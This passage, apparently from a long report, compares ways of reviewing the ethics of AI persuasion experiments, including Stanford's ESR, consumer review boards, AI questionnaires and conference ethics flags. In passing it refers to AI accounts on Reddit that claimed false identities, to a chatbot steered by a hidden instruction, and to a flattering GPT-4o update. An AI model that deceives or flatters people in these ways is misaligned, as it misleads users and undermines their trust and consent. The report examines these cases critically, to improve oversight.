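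The biggest difference is that volunteers in an infection trial know they will be infected and can leave, while subjects of a covert experiment can't withdraw because they don't know they are in one. Sen and colleagues would let researchers justify the secrecy to a committee and debrief subjects afterwards. But no committee would let doctors secretly infect the public on those terms, so a framework that closely followed the medical model would rule out experiments like the one on Reddit.

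The framework has not been put into practice. Sen and colleagues provide decision trees for researchers and committees but do not estimate what the extra review would cost. They describe the paper as the beginning of a conversation.

### Making a grant conditional on review

Stanford University has tested a different kind of specialised review on real projects. Its Ethics and Society Review looks at the long-range risks to society that American ethics committees leave out. Researchers who want an AI grant from a Stanford institute must submit a short statement of these risks and explain how they will reduce them.

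After the funder picks the proposals it wants to support, at least two academics read each one, including one from the project's broad field and one who brings a different perspective. They can pass the project, ask for a response or, as a last resort, advise against funding it. The funder makes the final decision.

*ESR* (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021) evaluates the first year, when the panel reviewed 41 proposals. The panel asked researchers on all six large projects and ten of the 35 small ones for a response, and eventually supported every project. Researchers from 23 of the small projects answered a survey, and 58% of them said the review had influenced their design. All were willing to use it again, though 37% of those whose projects had passed without further questions would do so only if required.

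These figures are better evidence that researchers can tolerate the process than that it makes research safer. Only four of the 16 people interviewed could name a concrete change to their project, although six others were at an early stage and expected the review to affect their work. One team considered rebuilding its research around privacy. But the evaluation relied on researchers' own accounts, and a few had applied for the grants partly because they liked the idea of the review.

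A panel like Stanford's might have asked the Reddit team how covert AI accounts would affect trust in the forum, and whether a propagandist could reuse the model the team had trained on successful comments. But it would probably have left the ordinary ethics committee to deal with the lies told to individual users. In the Stanford panel's first year, 14 of the 35 statements for small projects discussed matters such as consent and data security, which Bernstein and colleagues treated as a misunderstanding of the new review's purpose. The panel also planned to revisit funded projects only once a year, so the Reddit team could have switched to personalised arguments and finished its four-month experiment between two checks.

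Applicants have fairly little extra work to do. The statement for a small grant is about a page long, and one researcher described setting aside two hours to think of bad uses for the team's technology. Finding reviewers with enough time is harder. By November 2024, the Stanford panel had reviewed over 160 proposals worth more than $67 million, according to a letter from Stanford HAI (2024), the institute whose grants the panel reviews. In the letter, members of the programme advised the US National Science Foundation (NSF) that adding one or two reviewers to its existing panels might take less time than creating a separate process.

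UIDP's *Contemporary Concerns* (2024) explains that the NSF had asked for advice because the 2022 CHIPS and Science Act directs it to include ethical and social considerations when it judges proposals. The European Union had already tried ethics review at the funding stage on a much larger scale. *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020 grant proposals* reports that every proposal in line for funding under the EU's Horizon 2020 research programme went through an ethics procedure. Applicants filled in a checklist, and two or more outside experts screened the proposals that needed a closer look.

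Funders of AI persuasion research could quickly make outside review a condition of their grants. Coefficient Giving, which paid for the stealth chatbot experiment, could have required an outside review of the hidden instruction, even though Yale and Columbia had exempted the study. Funders have no such influence over researchers who pay for their own work.

### Boards for companies that study their customers

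Companies usually pay for their own research. In *Consumer Subject Review Boards* (2013), the law professor Ryan Calo suggested a review system for them, a year before Facebook's emotion experiment became public. The government or industry would first commission a set of principles for consumer research, much as the US government did with the Belmont Report. Each company that studies consumers on a large scale would then create a small committee of employees with different training, such as lawyers and engineers.

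The committee would quickly approve projects clearly meant to benefit consumers and examine the others more closely. Calo's example of the second kind is a study of how long cinema audiences will sit through advertisements before they demand a refund.

These boards would fill a large gap by covering product tests that a company never intends to publish. Such a board would have reviewed OpenAI's test of its flattering GPT-4o update, but it might have approved the test, since the company presumably meant the update to improve the product. The board would have caught the problem only if its rules treated a chatbot's emotional influence as a reason for closer review.

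In a comment reproduced in Stanford CIS's *Not all creepy*, Calo later said that Facebook "would have fared better" with such a board. The company would have had established criteria and a record of when and why it approved the experiment. That would have helped Facebook defend itself, but users would still have had no chance to refuse to take part.

Calo chose internal committees because companies need to work quickly and protect trade secrets. The committees would be cheap, but employees would be judging their employer's projects, and Calo admits that the system would be "rife with opportunities to pervert and game". As a safeguard, the Federal Trade Commission could offer a safe harbour, giving some legal protection to companies whose committees were strong and transparent enough. Companies would then have a reason to let outsiders see how the committees work.

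The Federal Trade Commission does not seem to have offered one. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Beyond the Common Rule* recounts how scholars developed the idea further after the Facebook experiment. The committees at some AI companies resemble Calo's boards, but the companies set them up voluntarily, without the common principles that Calo wanted.

### Checklists and advisers for ordinary committees

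A university can improve its existing committee much more cheaply than it can create a new one, for example by bringing in people who understand the technology. In Report on Research Compliance (2024), McCaffery, a committee staff member, recommends inviting experts to meetings about AI and says that part of her job is "to realize what I don't know". The Common Rule already allows committees to invite experts, though the experts can't vote.

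Another option is to ask researchers for more information. Northeastern University's *New Form* (2025) introduces a questionnaire for all research on people that uses AI. Researchers have to explain risks such as bias and "hallucinations" (false statements made up by AI models). The form does not change what the committee expects of a study. NC State University has guidance for studies in which AI interacts with participants or manipulates their environment, which include most persuasion experiments. In January 2026, Rutgers University released a guide to consent in AI studies, according to Rutgers AI Ethics Lab's *AI in Human Subjects Research* (2026).

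Many of the more detailed schemes, such as MRCT Center's *Framework for Review of Clinical Research Involving AI* (2025), are for medicine. Eto, Miller and Lifson (2026) propose matching the level of oversight to an AI project's maturity and its possible effect on people. Maturity is a sensible guide for a diagnostic tool moving from the laboratory to the clinic, but it is of little use in reviewing a persuasion experiment, because researchers can make a finished commercial chatbot manipulative by adding a paragraph to its instructions.

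A questionnaire for persuasion experiments should therefore ask for the chatbot's instructions and some of its messages. Jaidka and Ahmed, who analysed the Reddit comments, argue in *How Far Did They Go?* that telling people an AI is present is not enough, and they call for audits of how AI systems make themselves credible. A committee could run a small audit itself. More than two fifths of the surviving comments claimed a false identity, so a random sample of ten would have had a better than 99% chance of including at least one of these. Ten comments of typical length would have taken about ten minutes to read.

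That check works only if the researchers provide a fair sample, and it has to be repeated when they change the design. It would also have been little help with the stealth chatbot experiment, because the individual messages were mild and the problem was that participants didn't know about the instruction behind them.

Universities now have less federal help in writing these forms. The Secretary's Advisory Committee on Human Research Protections (SACHRP), which advised the US health department, had started to consider AI. Its *IRB Considerations on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Human Subjects Research* (2022) concluded that much AI research was "compliant but not necessarily adequately protective". It mainly addressed research on large collections of personal data, which often qualifies for exemptions written before such research was common.

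SACHRP also noted that a committee can count the benefits society may get from a study's findings, but the rules discourage it from counting the harm that applying those findings may do to groups. A committee reviewing a study of how to persuade voters may therefore count how the findings would help governments resist propaganda without counting how they would help propagandists. SACHRP thought that many harms to groups would be better handled at the federal level, because leaving them to each institution would make protections inconsistent.

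HHS terminated SACHRP on 31 March 2025, according to its *SACHRP Committee* page. The federal office that oversees ethics committees also shrank that spring to about ten staff, compared with about 40 when fully staffed, according to the advocacy group Public Citizen. There is no sign of a federal proposal on AI persuasion experiments since then, and universities now have the patchwork that SACHRP warned about.

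### Giving faculty committees the power to refuse

Zurich's faculty committee could only advise the Reddit team. An obvious reform is to make such a committee's decisions binding, so that researchers need its approval before they begin a study. The committee had recommended that the team comply fully with the platform's rules. If that recommendation had been binding, the experiment could not have gone ahead unless the moderators agreed to an exception.

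The committee might not have imposed the condition, since it still considered the risks minimal after investigating the experiment. Its decision might not have bound the lead researcher either, who had left the university by the time the experiment began. The stricter review that Zurich has promised could reach the same result if the committee judges the risks the same way.

Cases at American universities show that giving review boards binding power isn't enough. Minnesota's board could have refused the Linux study if the researchers had submitted it in time and the board had recognised it as research on people. Yale and Columbia could have required a clearer consent form for the stealth chatbot experiment, but they exempted it.

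Binding review takes more work than advisory review. Researchers need a way to appeal, because a mistaken refusal can end a project, and the committee has to give reasons it could defend on appeal. It must also review changes promptly, or researchers will be tempted to make them without asking. This extra work is reasonable for experiments that deceive people without their agreement. A faculty that required a binding decision before every opinion survey would benefit much less from it.

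### Checks by journals and conferences

Journals and conferences can reach researchers whose universities have weak rules, because almost every academic wants to publish. AI conferences have increasingly used this power. In 2021, the organisers of NeurIPS, one of the largest, accepted several papers only on ethical conditions and rejected one on ethical grounds.

The best evidence about what happens afterwards comes from Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026), in *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*. At another large conference, the International Conference on Learning Representations, reviewers can tick a box to flag a paper for ethics review. Nishi and colleagues found 446 flagged papers that the conference had rejected or the authors had withdrawn, and that later appeared in a new version. They then compared the two versions:

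- In 217 cases, the authors made no visible change related to the concern.
- In 153, they mainly changed the wording, for instance by adding a discussion of possible harms.
- In 76, or 17%, they changed the methods or procedures. Some removed identifying details or added consent.

Many authors made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped those concessions after the rejection. Usually only one of the three to five reviewers had raised the ethical concern, so the next set of reviewers might not notice it.

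The 17% figure doesn't show how well flags work overall, because some of the concerns may have been mistaken and Nishi and colleagues could not count authors who abandoned a project because of a flag. The sample also covers AI research in general, much of which involves no experiments on people. Still, the figure gives little reason to expect that an ethics check at the end of a project will change how researchers carry it out.

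A check at publication comes too late for people who have already taken part in a persuasion experiment, as it did for the subjects of the Linux and Facebook studies. It protects people only if researchers expect it and design their study accordingly.

Nishi and colleagues suggest two ways to make these checks more effective. Authors would confidentially tell the next conference about any earlier ethics flags, and an ethics reviewer there would reassess the concern without seeing the previous verdict. Conferences could also require an ethics submission before researchers collect data. People outside Zurich would then have seen the Reddit team's plan, but organisers would have to review many projects that never become papers.

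Reviewers could also examine a study after it ends. In *Why research ethics should add retrospective review*, Dawson, Lignou and colleagues (2019) argue that advance approval has become a "tick box" exercise for some researchers and that retrospective review should supplement it. Such review suits AI persuasion experiments unusually well because the software can keep every message. In an afternoon, a reviewer could compare a random sample of conversations with the approved instructions. This would come too late for that study's participants, but researchers would know that someone would read what the chatbot had told participants.

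### The case against more review

The most persuasive objection to specialised review is that ordinary committees already have the powers they need. An American ethics committee can demand the chatbot's instructions, invite an expert, require changes or refuse a study. Without a specialist's help, the Zurich committee saw that the Reddit plan was exceptionally difficult. On this view, universities should get their committees to use these powers before adding another layer of review.

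This is largely right about American universities, but wrong about companies, which usually don't have to review their experiments, and about universities like Zurich, where the committee can only advise. It also wouldn't extend the review to cover harm to society.

The next objection is that review slows down defensive research while propagandists face no review. Orchinik and Rand found that a short warning roughly halved an AI's influence on political opinions. Governments could use that finding to protect voters, but it would be much less useful if it arrived after the election. Full review can already take months, and a specialised panel could add several weeks. Frustrated researchers might also turn to private funding or move their studies to countries with weaker rules, leaving participants with less protection.

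Delay is a real drawback, but its extent depends on how many studies go to the specialists. A university could send them only experiments in which the AI has a hidden goal, may lie, or talks to people who haven't agreed to take part. The Reddit and stealth chatbot experiments would have gone to the specialists, but most survey experiments in which participants knowingly argue with an AI would not. Propagandists face no review, which is a good reason to make review fast but doesn't justify treating people as propagandists would. Publishing the results may also teach propagandists which methods work.

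Critics can also argue that a panel reviewing effects on society could block research whose findings it dislikes. It might, for example, consider a study of persuasion against immigration more dangerous than one of persuasion in favour of it. This possible bias is a reason to limit the panel to advising researchers on how to reduce risks, as Stanford's panel does in nearly every case. An American ethics committee, by contrast, can stop a study, so there is a good argument for keeping politics out of its decisions.

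Additional paperwork may not lead to more careful thought. Bernstein and colleagues themselves warn that complex rules can produce "ethical window dressing". Researchers could learn which answers satisfy an AI questionnaire and copy them from one application to the next, especially now that a chatbot can write them. To prevent this, a committee has to examine material that is harder to fake, such as the chatbot's actual messages, rather than ask longer questions.

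Finally, specialist reviewers may be too lenient towards their own field. The people who know most about AI persuasion experiments are those who run them. They may need a colleague's approval for a similar study next year, and they may have come to see deception as a normal part of the work. The Stanford panel keeps its first comments anonymous to avoid damaging relations between colleagues, which suggests that reviewers do feel this pressure. Specialists could also be too strict if they have built their careers on warning about AI manipulation and see it where there is none.

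Stanford pairs a reviewer from the field with one from outside it, which reduces both dangers. For persuasion experiments, the outsider could be an experienced forum moderator or someone who has taken part in a deceptive study. The expert would explain what the chatbot is likely to do, and the outsider would be better able to judge whether people would mind.
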